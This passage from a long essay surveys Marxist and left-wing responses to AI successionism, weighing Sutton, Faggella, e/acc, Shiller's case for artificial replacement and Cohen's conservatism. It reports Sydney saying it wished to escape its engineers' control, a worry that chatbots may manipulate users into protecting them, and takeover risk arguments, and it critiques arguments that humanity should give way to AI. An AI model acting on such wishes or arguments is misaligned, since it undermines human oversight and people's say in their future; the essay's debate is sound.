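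Wright's own answer is that Marx was explaining *changes* in profit, and that these come from people who work harder or smarter. If the seamstress works a ninth hour, she adds another £20 and the surplus rises to £80. The surplus also rises to £80 if farmers and builders find better methods that cut the time it takes to produce what she needs from five hours to four, which lowers her wage to £80. Wright argues that a robot taxi does neither, because machines have only particular causal powers, while people have "universal causal powers". When people start ordering restaurant meals at home, human drivers notice and begin delivering them between passengers, while the robots go on driving as before.

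This is a better answer than the dogmatic one, but it depends on what machines can do at the time. Wright uses "working smarter" to mean finding ways to get more from the same inputs. If AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, as METR's assessors think, then by his own test some machines may have begun to create value. He allows for this, since he expects "hybrid capital" (machines that produce surplus value until their limits show) and eventually machines that can do everything people can.

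Wright then says what he thinks of machines succeeding people, which very few writers on the left do. He writes that once people have escaped the rule of capital, they may build machines that are their equals and probably won't take orders. These machines would go further than people, who might no longer be able to keep up. Wright hopes the machines would then put people "to gentle pasture", with "loving respect", because we should want our children to surpass us.

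Many parents hope their daughter will do better than they did, but few look forward to her keeping them as a farmer keeps a retired horse, with no say in the arrangements. Wright describes something closest to *rule by machines*, and he views it favourably. Although he is the firmest defender of human labour discussed here, he therefore comes closer to successionism than the critics of Marx's humanism do. This is less surprising because his defence of people, like Mason's, rests on what only they can do.

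### Rikowski and Ross: people as capital

Glenn Rikowski, a Marxist theorist of education, thinks that capital is already replacing people from the inside. *Alien Life* (Rikowski, 2015) recounts that he first made the case in a seminar paper and then in a 2003 article in *Historical Materialism*. He starts from the claim that labour-power, the ability to work, exists only inside living people. An employer who wants better labour-power therefore needs different people, who are more punctual, adaptable and willing to retrain, and schools help to produce them. Economists call skills "human capital", and Rikowski takes the phrase literally, arguing that people are becoming a form of capital.

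The seamstress's daughter might choose her school subjects by starting salary and describe her patience as a selling point. But she might also take up the cello because it looks good on an application, and then find that she loves it. Rikowski's claim makes more sense as a description of a conflict within people, who need to sell themselves and sometimes resent it. It can't be true of the whole person, because if people had turned into capital completely, nobody would be left to resent it.

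Ross thinks transhumanists would end this conflict in capital's favour. His article, published in *New Proposals* in the same year as Noonan's and Steinhoff's, is closer to Noonan's position. Marx wrote of "the conversion of things into persons and the conversion of persons into things". Ross sees both happening today, as machines learn to speak and people try to become tireless and easy to repair. He argues that if people moved into digital worlds, living and dead labour would merge into "undead capital", whose only purpose is its own growth.

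Suppose the widower in Hull uploads his mind to a rented server, and the company then raises the rent so that he has to do data entry to keep running. Capital would have almost complete power over him, since he could neither retire nor die of overwork. But if he and his neighbours owned the server, he could read about football forever instead. So the example supports Ross's fear of capital more than his claim that uploading itself destroys the human, for which he needs a separate argument. His practical advice is moderate. He would set no limit on how sophisticated technology becomes, but he wants people to keep a cautious distance from it and make sure that it doesn't control them.

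### One opponent, two objections

Humanists and antihumanists can both refuse to hand the world to capital. Ross refuses because capital absorbs living human beings. Degen objects to a way of organising work that makes owners and workers alike serve an end none of them chose, and this objection doesn't depend on a human essence. *Inhuman Power*, which criticises Marx's humanism, also condemns a future in which capital discards people. People who hold any of these views would oppose the three companies in the case of *imposed replacement*, and they could campaign together without agreeing about what a human being is.

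Their different reasons would later lead them to disagree. Suppose the last people have died, and the androids in the bearings factory rise up, throw out the managing software and run the place together. Somebody who objected only to capital's rule could call this a happy ending. A humanist might be pleased for the androids but would still regret that humanity had died out.

Suspicion of capital gives nobody a reason to refuse the *chosen handover*, but it is more useful in Leeds. The residents could ask what happens when their system raises taxes on business. If it reverses the increase whenever investors threaten to leave, then investors are deciding tax policy, and a more obedient machine wouldn't give the residents control.

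### Machines as workers

If an android can produce surplus value, then by Marx's arithmetic its employer can exploit it, since it adds £160 and receives £100. But the arithmetic alone doesn't show that the android is wronged, because a water mill also gives its owner more than it costs to maintain, and the mill isn't wronged. The seamstress has a complaint because she has her own uses for those three hours, and an android would have one only if it would rather be doing something else.

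Villarreal (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Universal Machines, and Killing Bourgeois Dreams*, uses Althusser to argue that some language models are already subjects. In Althusser's example, a policeman shouts "hey you", and the man who turns round becomes a suspect in his own eyes. Villarreal thinks a model responds similarly when a user tells it that it is a reporter or a scientist, because it then writes as one. In 2023 a journalist explained the "shadow self" to Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, which declared its love and said it wished to escape its engineers' control. Microsoft added an instruction forbidding Sydney to discuss itself.

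But Villarreal counts the text that a model receives as its experiences, and a sceptic would deny that the text is experience. Playing a role doesn't show that the model has experiences. The same model can play a contented worker and, an hour later, a rebel, and a union organiser wouldn't know which to believe. A machine would give better evidence if it kept making the same complaint under different prompts and gave up something it wanted in order to press it. Wright says that machines withhold work too, since they break down, but a broken sewing machine hasn't chosen to stop, as a striker has.

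If machines could have such complaints, people would have practical as well as moral reasons to take their side. The pseudonymous newsletter Councilist Heterox Idea raises the concern that conscious AI systems would be "competing to be exploited", and that owners would then neglect the people they no longer needed. Union members have faced competition from lower-paid workers before. Britain's main engineering union excluded women until 1943, but employers hired them anyway, at lower pay. If androids could demand rest and better wages, firms would find it harder to use them to undercut human workers.

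The comparison has limits, because an employer could replace striking androids with ten thousand copies of one that refused to strike, which no employer could do with a woman worker in 1943. A union of people and androids would need rules about copying before it could win anything. It would also have good reason to oppose a future in which only the androids remained, because the firm would already be developing a cheaper model to replace them.

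## Who argues for AI successors, and what the left shares with them

Hardly anyone on the left has argued that machines should take humanity's place. Wright comes closest, but he hopes only that machines would keep us in a comfortable retirement. Most people who argue for it are roboticists, AI researchers or investors, and they reason from evolution and physics far more often than from political theory. But several of their premises also appear in left-wing writing, and Mason suspects that left-wing academics have made people less able to resist the conclusion.

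### People who welcome succession

Moravec was arguing for AI successors in the 1980s. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes a 1989 article in which he wrote that our genes, after four billion years of competing with one another, "have finally outsmarted themselves" by producing machines that will replace us. He called these machines "the children of our minds," thought we should be glad for them, and said this was why he was less alarmed than other people. The metaphor makes human extinction seem as normal as parents dying before their children.

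In 2015 Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" because Musk didn't agree that people should let digital minds take over. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) recounts the quarrel. Page has never set out his view in print, so it is known only at second hand. According to Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, he regards digital minds as a "natural and desirable" stage in the evolution of the cosmos, and expects things to turn out well if people leave those minds free. That wording comes from the physicist Max Tegmark's summary of Page's side of an argument with Musk.

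Richard Sutton, who won a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training machines by trial and reward), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI or to AI-augmented people is inevitable. He gave four reasons. First, no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, so people have no agreed view of how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works. Third, they won't stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

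None of the four steps implies that succession would be good, and Sutton accepts that it could go badly. He welcomes it for separate reasons. He thinks understanding intelligence would be a triumph for science. From "the point of view of the universe", he says, a world of things that copy themselves without knowing how, such as plants and people, is giving way to a world of things whose makers understand them and can redesign them. He is also open to change because he thinks the current situation is "pretty bad". In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, he recommends meeting this transition with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Truthdig quotes him as saying that machines may "displace us from existence" and that we shouldn't resist.

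However, Sutton also told Patel it was very important that any change be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This is hard to reconcile with the change being inevitable, because a change nobody can prevent is voluntary only for people who would have chosen it anyway.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants AI to succeed humanity only if it is a "worthy successor", one so far beyond people that they would want it to replace them. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences, which people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. As Vox reports, he told them that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is a torch carrying that flame and perhaps not the best one. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), once a believer himself, takes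 Faggella to mean that people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. By Faggella's argument, a machine that out-competed everyone but felt nothing would not be worthy, because consciousness would be lost.

Some of his guests would accept a successor on easier terms. A researcher from a large AI company said over drinks that he was fine with people not surviving, because AI systems learn from human text and the human spirit would live on in them. A biologist hoped people would merge with AI and expected only a select group to make it through. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella told him he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed. Faggella seems to be about right that the room was unusual. Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*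 that the computer scientist Jaron Lanier thinks the believers are few but hold influential positions.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is less particular about who succeeds us. The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded it in 2022 and wrote about it under the name Beff Jezos. He starts from a theory in physics that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more energy and turn more of it into waste heat. He infers that the universe favours ever more capable systems, and he wants people to speed this up. He writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", which sounds more like indifference to our survival than a wish for us to disappear. The investor Marc Andreessen has listed e/acc writers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up programme Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his profile. Either could support building faster without accepting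 the physics.

Musk is the hardest to place. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. He had used the same image in 2014, but that time he said he hoped people weren't just that. Torres reports that the psychologist Gary Marcus took the new post to mean that the richest man in the world is ready to replace humans with machines. But Musk didn't write that people should die out. Oligarch Watch's *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act* quotes an earlier remark in which almost all intelligence becomes digital while biological intelligence serves as a "backstop". A bootloader also stays on the disk after startup, so the image fits Leeds at least as well as it fits extinction.

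### People who only expect it

Someone can help to build AI without being a successionist. An engineer at a large AI company told Teslo that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome", but he couldn't see any other option once superintelligence arrived, and he was more afraid that everyone would die.

A forecast can have much the same effect as approval, though. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes an essay by Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, *The future of AI is already written*, which argues that people can only choose whether to hasten the revolution themselves or wait for others to start it. Someone who believes this has little reason to stop working on AI, even if they dislike the result. By contrast, someone who welcomes succession but thinks others could still prevent it has to persuade them.

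### Their opponents

Jan Kulveit, an AI-safety researcher, published *The Memetics of AI Successionism* in October 2025 to explain why the belief that AI should succeed humanity spreads. He argues that it relieves discomfort. A programmer who works to make AI more capable, despite knowing the arguments that it could kill everyone, wants to think of herself as a good person. Believing that machines are humanity's rightful heirs lets her see her work as noble. The belief also helps people who grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete or who want to be on the winning side. Kulveit expects chatbots to spread it too, since a chatbot that persuades users it is conscious can get them to protect it.

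He says he is not asking whether the belief is true, though he thinks it is false and dangerous. One reader objected that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering them, and that someone could write a very similar essay about AI safety. The objection is fair, since people who try to save the world from AI can also see themselves as heroes.

Kulveit does list some direct replies in an appendix, and one concerns the *chosen handover*. He says that some future humanity may want to hand over, but that people today are far less wise, individually and collectively, than they could become. Choosing to hand over after becoming much wiser would be very different from losing control in a race. Steinhoff could make the same argument, since he wants a free society to come first.

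In the Vox article, Samuel calls for a new humanism. She thinks the usual kind, which looks for traits that only humans have and values people as they are now, can't answer the successionists. She quotes Pope Leo's appeal to "remain profoundly human" and objects that humans have always changed, since even farming altered the shape of our jaws. She argues that nothing has value from a cosmic vantage point. Things are valuable *to* someone, and "we're valuable to us". This avoids the problem with Mason's list of human traits, because people remain valuable to themselves even when a machine learns to talk. It also leaves them free to change, and she wants them to decide together what to become. Her view is close to that of Dyer-Witheford, who asked who controls humanity's transformation of itself.

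Teslo writes mainly for people who would be satisfied with human survival, not for those who welcome extinction. She warns them that even the futures AI researchers call good would preserve less than they imagine. She finds almost no satisfying account of how people would "remain useful to one another", a worry Noonan also had.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström belongs to the successionists' wider circle but opposes them. In the blog post *Porträtterad i Morgenbladet*, Häggström (2026) excerpts a Norwegian newspaper profile that places him for over a decade in a subculture of technologists, transhumanists and radical philosophers. Its headline is that the AI companies are playing Russian roulette with humanity and "we must brake". Five days after the profile appeared, Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, called for the emergency brakes "pretty much immediately"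 because of METR's findings about Anthropic. He is also uneasy about his old circle's influence, and dreads that politicians might use Bostrom's paper on the best time to launch superintelligence as a guide to policy.

### Do AI-safety writers want humans to last?

Torres thinks most of this opposition does not come from concern for our species' survival. The best-known warning about AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* says Yudkowsky and Soares "don't actually care about whether our species goes extinct" and would build superintelligence if they thought they could control it. Torres quotes Yudkowsky wondering whether people are "kind of too sad in some ways", and says Yudkowsky's ideal future is digital beings living in huge simulations.

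Soares had in effect answered part of this in a 2023 essay, *Cosmopolitan Values Don't Come Free*. He wrote that he would count a future full of strange artificial minds as a win, provided they were having some sort of fun. But he thinks an AI built with present methods would most likely kill everyone and leave nothing in the universe that anyone, human or otherwise, could enjoy. So he admits to wanting much of what Torres accuses him of wanting, but denies that this makes him indifferent to people being killed.

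Of the four cases, Soares accepts *transformation* and rejects *imposed replacement*. Torres is right to point this out, because someone who signs a petition against "human extinction" may have a different future in mind from the person who drafted it. But the charge of not caring goes too far. A couple who wouldn't mind if their great-grandchildren lived as software can still strongly object to someone murdering their children.

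The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives a different answer. In an open letter that Torres quotes, he says that banning smarter-than-human AI for ever would condemn people to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". He wants to give scientists time to make such a system safe. If people could establish "to our own satisfaction" that a godlike AI shared their values, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's, according to Teslo. He defends this *rule by machines* as the best available option. Alexander doesn't want to impose anything on anyone, but the word "our" is difficult, because a few hundred researchers might well be satisfied years before most people had heard the question.

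Others reject even this. Jan Leike, an AI-safety researcher at Anthropic, disavows the "silent consensus" that Ball describes, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants people to stay in control by having AI systems monitor one another. Mowshowitz praises Barak's proposal but notes that it depends on limiting the speed of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to do. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thinks that Amodei's writing and his colleagues' statements point towards handover. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI-safety community supports it. The estimate comes from someone who had lived in San Francisco for three weeks, so it supports the claim that the view is common better than it supports the exact figure.

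### Premises in common

The case for AI successors depends on several premises, most of which have some support on the left. Many entries in this table are inferences, since few of these writers discuss successionism.

| Premise | Left-wing writers who share it | Left-wing writers who reject it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People have no fixed form that they ought to keep | Steinhoff, Dyer-Witheford, critical posthumanists, xenofeminists, Negarestani | Noonan |
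| A machine could have what matters most in people | Negarestani, Wright | Noonan, and Hester if the machine doesn't care for anyone |
| History or nature is heading towards greater minds, which is a reason to help | Nobody without reservations | Althusser, xenofeminists |
| Nobody can stop the machines | Nobody, though *Inhuman Power* thinks only a revolution could | Mason, Demarty |
| It doesn't matter who has these goods, so long as somebody does | Nobody outright, though Negarestani comes near it | Marx, on the most natural reading, and most of the others |

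Althusser is missing from the first row because he denied only that a human essence explains society, which leaves open what people should keep. The last row matters most because a person can accept everything above it and still ask why people should give way to the machines instead of living beside them. Successionists may have a good answer, but they can't get it from the left's doubts about human nature.

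Page and Sutton sound most like the left when they talk about freedom. The University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports Sutton's view that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. Negarestani agrees, and so would anyone who thinks the androids in the bearings factory could have a real complaint. But Sutton also suggests that the machines may eventually succeed us. The case against slavery doesn't support that, because freeing enslaved people, as abolitionists wanted, didn't require everyone else to die out.

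Sutton's first step is that nobody is in charge of humanity's future, and that competing firms and states push it in a direction none of them chose. This step is more surprising, because Marxists have long said the same. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon makes the same point about AI. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, roon writes that organisations, whatever their original goal, "converge to bringing it about faster and giving more of oneself to it". This reads like a description of Marx's automatic subject, with superintelligence in place of profit.

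Marxists and Sutton draw opposite conclusions from humanity's lack of common control. A Marxist thinks that people lack it because of how they have organised production, and that they could organise it differently. Sutton treats the lack of control as a fixed condition, and in the abstract of his talk he warns against centralised control based on fear. When Patel pressed him about handing power to beings that people don't understand, he pointed out that most people have never had any influence over nuclear weapons or nation states. The seamstress in Leicester would say this as a complaint, but Sutton offers it as a reason to feel less anxious about AI.

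### Marxist humanists and the AI-risk debate

Many AI-risk writers agree with Marxist humanists that people should keep control of their future and that a race between companies is a bad way to decide it. The two groups disagree about whether it matters who owns the machines.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, gives the standard version of the risk argument. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI won't stop at human ability, that a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, and that present methods will very probably give it the wrong ones. They expect this to cause human extinction unless governments intervene aggressively. Class plays no part in the argument, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill owners and workers alike.

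Suppose instead that engineers solve this problem, and a superintelligence does exactly what its few shareholders intend. Those shareholders would have more power than any dictator in history, which is Mason's worst fear. Many risk writers would also be horrified, but they would need an argument about power that *The Problem* doesn't contain. If a democratic socialist government built the machine instead, with its source code on a public server, but got the goals slightly wrong, the project would satisfy Demarty's rules and the machine would still kill everyone. Noonan saw this danger more clearly than most Marxists, since he doubted that a superintelligence would care about people, whoever built it.

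Marxists can therefore explain to risk writers why an AI company finds it so hard to slow down, and learn from them why taking over the company wouldn't be enough. They could both campaign to halt the race, and would only have to settle their disagreement when deciding who could restart it.

In practice, campaigners against data centres and campaigners against extinction rarely talk to each other. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, the blogger wennerberg (2026) recounts asking why at an event for *Hyperscale*, a book by the left-wing technology critic Paris Marx. The question got a laugh. Marx has called the AI apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that advertises the companies' products and distracts from ordinary harms. The companies may well benefit from the story, but that doesn't make it false, just as heart disease is real even though drug companies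 benefit when people worry about it.

### Did the left prepare the ground?

Mason argues that scholars who taught students to distrust human agency and human nature left them with no argument against giving machines control. Kulveit makes a related charge from outside the left. He thinks successionists can co-opt intuitions that people developed in campaigns against racism and speciesism, so that defending humanity starts to look like bigotry. He thinks they can also "twist" environmental guilt into the idea that it would be fair for something better to replace us.

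Literary critics have made similar claims. Adam Kirsch, in *The People Cheering for Humanity's End*, describes a revolt against humanity by environmentalists disgusted by what people have done to the planet and transhumanists who hope to leave the human condition behind. Commonweal finds a "posthumanist consensus" that the idea of the human is no longer a guide to what people ought to do. The New Atlantis' *Humanity Does Not Strike Back* describes Kirsch's thesis as being that the two groups converge. But Kirsch says they often want nothing to do with each other, and two groups can reach similar conclusions without influencing each other.

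The clearest evidence of influence is the word "speciesism". The psychologist Richard Ryder coined it in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* five years later. Page evidently got the word from the animal liberation movement, at least indirectly, but his use of it is nearly the reverse of what Ryder and Singer intended. Singer argued that greater intelligence doesn't entitle humans to disregard the suffering of animals. Faggella, in a post that Kulveit quotes, hopes for a being "above man as man is above rodents", which keeps the ranking by intelligence that Singer attacked and places a new being above humans.

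The evidence for environmental guilt is weaker. Kulveit quotes successionists for most of the ideas he lists, but for this one he quotes nobody and says only that they could use it. Faggella complains about "dumb apes", but he seems to object to their lack of intelligence, not to the damage they do to the environment. An alliance with environmentalists would also be awkward, because Verdon wants civilisation to use as much energy as it can get, and that is roughly what environmentalists feel guilty about.

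Academic antihumanism has one documented route into Silicon Valley, through Nick Land. He learned much of his philosophy from Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who belonged to the French left of the 1970s and wrote about the need to "accelerate the process". Andreessen named both Land and the e/acc writers as patron saints. But according to an essay quoted in Mind Matters (2026), most so-called accelerationists share Land's enthusiasm for speed but not for a future without humans, and hope instead to revive conservative traditions. Land added the celebration of that future himself, since nothing in Althusser or Foucault recommends celebrating it.

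The idea of AI successors is also older than the antihumanist theory that supposedly prepared people for it. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler told a New Zealand newspaper that people were "creating our own successors". In 1966, the year Foucault published his image of the face in the sand, the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén published a pseudonymous novel whose narrator, apparently a computer, is writing a history of the world. The Norwegian profile of Häggström quotes the narrator's view that the appearance of humans was important because computers could not have arisen without them. Alfvén hardly needed French philosophy to think of this. Musk made the same point decades later when he called humanity a bootloader. In a podcast with Sean Illing, Samuel suggests that successionism descends from old religious ideas about salvation and transcendence. Verdon's description of e/acc as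 a "meta-religion" supports her.

If anyone on the left made people more open to the idea of AI successors, it was more likely Marxists who loved technology. In 1929 the communist crystallographer J. D. Bernal published *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, in which he imagined people exchanging their bodies for machinery, linking their brains and moving into space. Those who preferred the old life would stay on Earth in a "human zoo", managed so well that they wouldn't notice they were in one. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who had millions of readers, admired the book enormously. Bernal wasn't an antihumanist, because he thought, as Trotsky did, that people should take rational control of nature, including their own.

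None of this rules out a more diffuse influence. A student who spends three years learning to be suspicious of the word "human" might later find it harder to defend humanity. Researchers could test this, for example by asking AI engineers what they studied and what they think of succession, but neither Mason nor Kulveit offers such evidence.

The left may have done more to help successionists by underestimating AI. Kulveit warns that defences of humanity that deny what machines can do "will not survive as capabilities advance". Many left-wing writers have relied on such defences, humanists as often as anyone. Demarty finds talk of superintelligence a little silly, and Noonan thought in 2021 that it was probably centuries away. A trade unionist who believed them would have had no reason to ask what people should demand if superintelligence came soon.

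Even a proven influence wouldn't show that any of these ideas is false. Eugenicists drew on Darwin, and he was still right about natural selection. But the causes of a belief matter when somebody offers the belief itself as evidence. If Kulveit is right about the programmer, her confidence that machines deserve the Earth is very weak evidence that they do, because she would feel it whether or not it was true. Her arguments still need an answer, and so do those of her opponents, whose beliefs also comfort them.

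How others use a writer's ideas does affect what the writer ought to say. If Althusser had lived to find an investor quoting him in favour of human extinction, he might have stated more prominently that he wanted the workers to live, but he would have had no reason to withdraw his account of why factories cut wages.

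## Would a better successor be a reason to give way?

If people could build minds wiser, kinder and happier than their own, as successionists believe, several left-wing defences of humanity would fail, because they depend on machines lacking something. But successionists would still have to show that people ought to give way to these machines. They argue that the machines would have greater value, that AI systems are our children, and that nobody can stop them anyway.

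### Shiller's case for better minds

The argument from greater value goes like this.

1. What matters is how much good there is in the lives the world contains, such as happiness, love and understanding, and not who lives them.
2. Artificial minds could live much better lives than people do, and use less land and energy.
3. To prefer people just because they are human is speciesism, a prejudice like racism.
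4. So once people can build such minds, they should let them take humanity's place.

According to *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, Faggella told his New York audience that they could tie their moral aspirations "eternally to 23 chromosomes" or ask cosmic questions instead. That makes the preference for humans sound petty but doesn't show that it is wrong. The philosopher Derek Shiller tries to show this in his 2017 *Bioethics* paper, *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. He assumes that people will be able to give artificial minds any morally relevant trait they choose, including consciousness, and that they can fairly easily leave out human vices such as cruelty.

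Shiller's argument begins with a familiar problem about future generations. Suppose people today burn as much coal as they like, and this makes life on the coast of Bangladesh hard in 2200. Burning the coal also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people living there in 2200 would never have existed if their ancestors had burned less. If their lives are still worth living, the coal hasn't made any of them worse off. Most people still think it was wrong to burn it. Shiller infers that we must have a duty not to choose a worse-off population over a better-off one, whoever belongs to it, rather than a duty to particular future individuals. He sees no good reason to limit this duty to avoiding harm. He thinks people should also bring about a much better-off population if they can do so with little sacrifice, and the best-off population might not be human.

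He also points out that nearly every large policy does both good and harm in the far future. If people counted only the harm, they could hardly do anything.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. Under his proposal, people would have fewer children or none, and the last of them would have their "artificial progeny" for company. He says this would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but doesn't say that anyone has a duty to take part. He also answers several objections. To those who think hardship gives life depth, he replies that designers can supply it and that evolution is unlikely to have hit on the ideal amount. To those who would rather improve humans, he replies that human bodies are hard to repair and would still need farmland. As for variety, he argues that artificial minds could vary more than people do, and that a "token number" of humans could live on in small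 communities.

Shiller goes much further in a footnote, where he finds it about as plausible that people should also eradicate all animal life and give its resources to artificial creatures, because wild animals suffer so much. Elsewhere in the paper he suggests returning part of the Earth to nature for the sake of diversity, but the footnote follows more naturally from his argument and shows how much the first premise permits.

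One can agree with Shiller about the coal without accepting that humanity should give way to artificial minds. Somebody will be living on that coast in 2200 whatever we do, and whoever they are, they will have a claim to a decent place to live. If nobody builds the artificial minds, nobody goes without anything they are owed. Shiller could reply that this view is too lenient, since it lets people leave the future merely decent when they could have made it superb with almost no sacrifice. That result is uncomfortable, but much less so than the conclusion that humanity should die out. Shiller says that readers may treat the paper as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

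### Cohen's reason to keep what exists

Shiller challenges sceptics to name something valuable in us that artificial minds couldn't replace, and he thinks naturalness is a poor answer. But the challenge depends on the assumption that people matter only for qualities that something else could also have. G. A. Cohen, an Oxford philosopher best known for a rigorous defence of Marx's theory of history, rejected this assumption shortly before his death in 2009.

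In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), Cohen defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate this with Michelangelo. Suppose he had carved his David from a unique material, and later found that he could destroy the statue and make a more beautiful Eve from the same material. On Cohen's view, he should leave David alone, because someone who would always replace a statue with a more beautiful one values only its beauty and not the statue itself.

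Cohen distinguishes the *particular value* of a good thing, which it has as the very thing it is, from *personal value*, which depends on someone's relation to it. A wedding dress that is worth nothing to a dealer may matter a great deal to the woman who wore it. He applies both ideas to human beings, arguing that we have reason to preserve them because they "exhibit a certain form of value" and also because "they are us". He acknowledged that conservatives of his kind "sacrifice value in order not to sacrifice things that have value".

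On the blog Crooked Timber, Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, was surprised that no tabloid had run the headline "Marxist philosopher endorses conservatism without abandoning socialism". The two positions can be combined because both can object to treating people as replaceable. The factory owner in Leicester values the seamstress for the collars she sews and replaces her when a robot sews more. Someone who values people only for the happiness or wisdom they contain would likewise replace humanity with a successor that contained more.

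Cohen's view doesn't clearly answer Shiller's proposal, which lets everyone alive finish their life. The proposal would only prevent the next generation of humans from existing, and Pugh and colleagues doubt that a bias towards existing things can protect people who don't exist yet. However, one of Cohen's own examples suggests a reply. All Souls College in Oxford has outlived all its past fellows, and today's fellows could end it without hurting anybody by never electing another. If a college can be an existing thing worth keeping, so can humanity, with its languages, feuds and unfinished cathedrals. This doesn't require a human essence either, since Cohen wanted All Souls to keep its character but didn't insist that it never change.

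Pugh and colleagues use this distinction to argue that Cohen's view allows a good deal of human enhancement. A woman who helps her husband overcome his envy is improving the man she loves, which is different from leaving him for someone nicer. Cohen was warier. He imagined a man replacing his defective flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes, and called the scene "ghastly". So his view counts clearly against newly built successors but less clearly against *transformation*, where each generation could say it was repairing the college rather than closing it.

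The more serious difficulty is that Cohen declined to say how much his conservative principle should count against other principles. He accepted that a big enough gain could justify a replacement, though people should still mourn what they had lost. A successionist can therefore keep proposing bigger gains, such as machines whose lives are a thousand times better than ours. In *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's essays, Bader (2013) adds that Eve would have particular value too once she existed. People would then have to be glad, or at least neutral, about a swap they had been right to oppose before it happened.

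Bader thinks these problems arise because Cohen treats being irreplaceable as additional value. He suggests saying instead that existing things have a status that others must respect. That may be too much to claim for a statue, but most people already think of one another this way. A hospital wouldn't let a gloomy patient die to give the bed to a more cheerful one. This kind of respect rules out *imposed replacement*, however much better the replacement would be. It doesn't rule out Shiller's proposal, which kills nobody, so the case for continuing the species has to rest on something weaker.

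Two later philosophers have tried to say what that might be. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, shows that people who want to maximise value can explain many of Cohen's examples by counting a thing's history as part of its worth. A new species can't have humanity's history, but it might have other merits that outweigh that history. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, starts from the fact that people become attached to the things that make up their lives, and that severing those attachments hurts. That gives nearly everyone now alive a reason to want humanity to go on. In the *chosen handover*, though, people might have lost that attachment over thirty years of debate, and then they would no longer have this reason.

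### Which side are you on?

Page's charge of speciesism implies that attachment to one's own kind is itself wrong. The British philosopher Bernard Williams disagreed in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us, and he thought humans would have only one question left to ask, "Which side are you on?" *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a post by Speaking of Research, quotes the question and applies it to a hostile invasion. The group defends experiments on animals, which shows why such loyalty makes people nervous.

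*A Sensible Speciesism?* defends Bernard Williams against several critics, including Julian Savulescu, a co-author of the paper on Cohen. Their complaints include that Williams underestimated how closely speciesism resembles racism and ignored how arbitrary species membership is. A set of teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, takes up the better question of why some loyalties are acceptable and others are not. For example, it isn't bigoted for a father to save his own daughter from a river before a stranger's, but it is bigoted for an employer to hire only white people.

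The answer depends partly on what people use the loyalty for. The employer denies applicants a fair chance that he owes them. The father owes the other child help, but he doesn't have to sacrifice his daughter to give it. In the same way, loyalty to humanity can't excuse keeping hens in misery or enslaving an android that can suffer, because the hens and the android have claims too. But it can explain why people would decline to disappear to make room for better beings, since those better beings have no claim to the space, least of all before anyone has built them.

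Samuel replies to the successionists that things are only ever valuable *to* someone. This answers Faggella's cosmic questions, because the cosmos isn't someone who can value things, but it has less force against other arguments for succession. As the teaching notes point out, even humans who side with nonhumans do so from a human point of view. An engineer who loves the machines more than her neighbours is a human valuing something, and Samuel can't appeal to a cosmic viewpoint to show that she is wrong. Shiller doesn't rely on a cosmic viewpoint either, since he starts from what ordinary people believe about coal.

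A Marxist humanist can avoid most of this argument, because people don't have to be better than anyone to demand a say in their own future. In 1957 Parliament allowed Liverpool to flood the Welsh village of Capel Celyn for a reservoir, though no Welsh MP voted for it. Liverpool had far more people, and they needed water, but the villagers could still object that others had decided what would happen to their home. The same complaint applies to the *imposed replacement* and, in a milder form, to *rule by machines*. Machines that had homes and lives of their own could also make this complaint.

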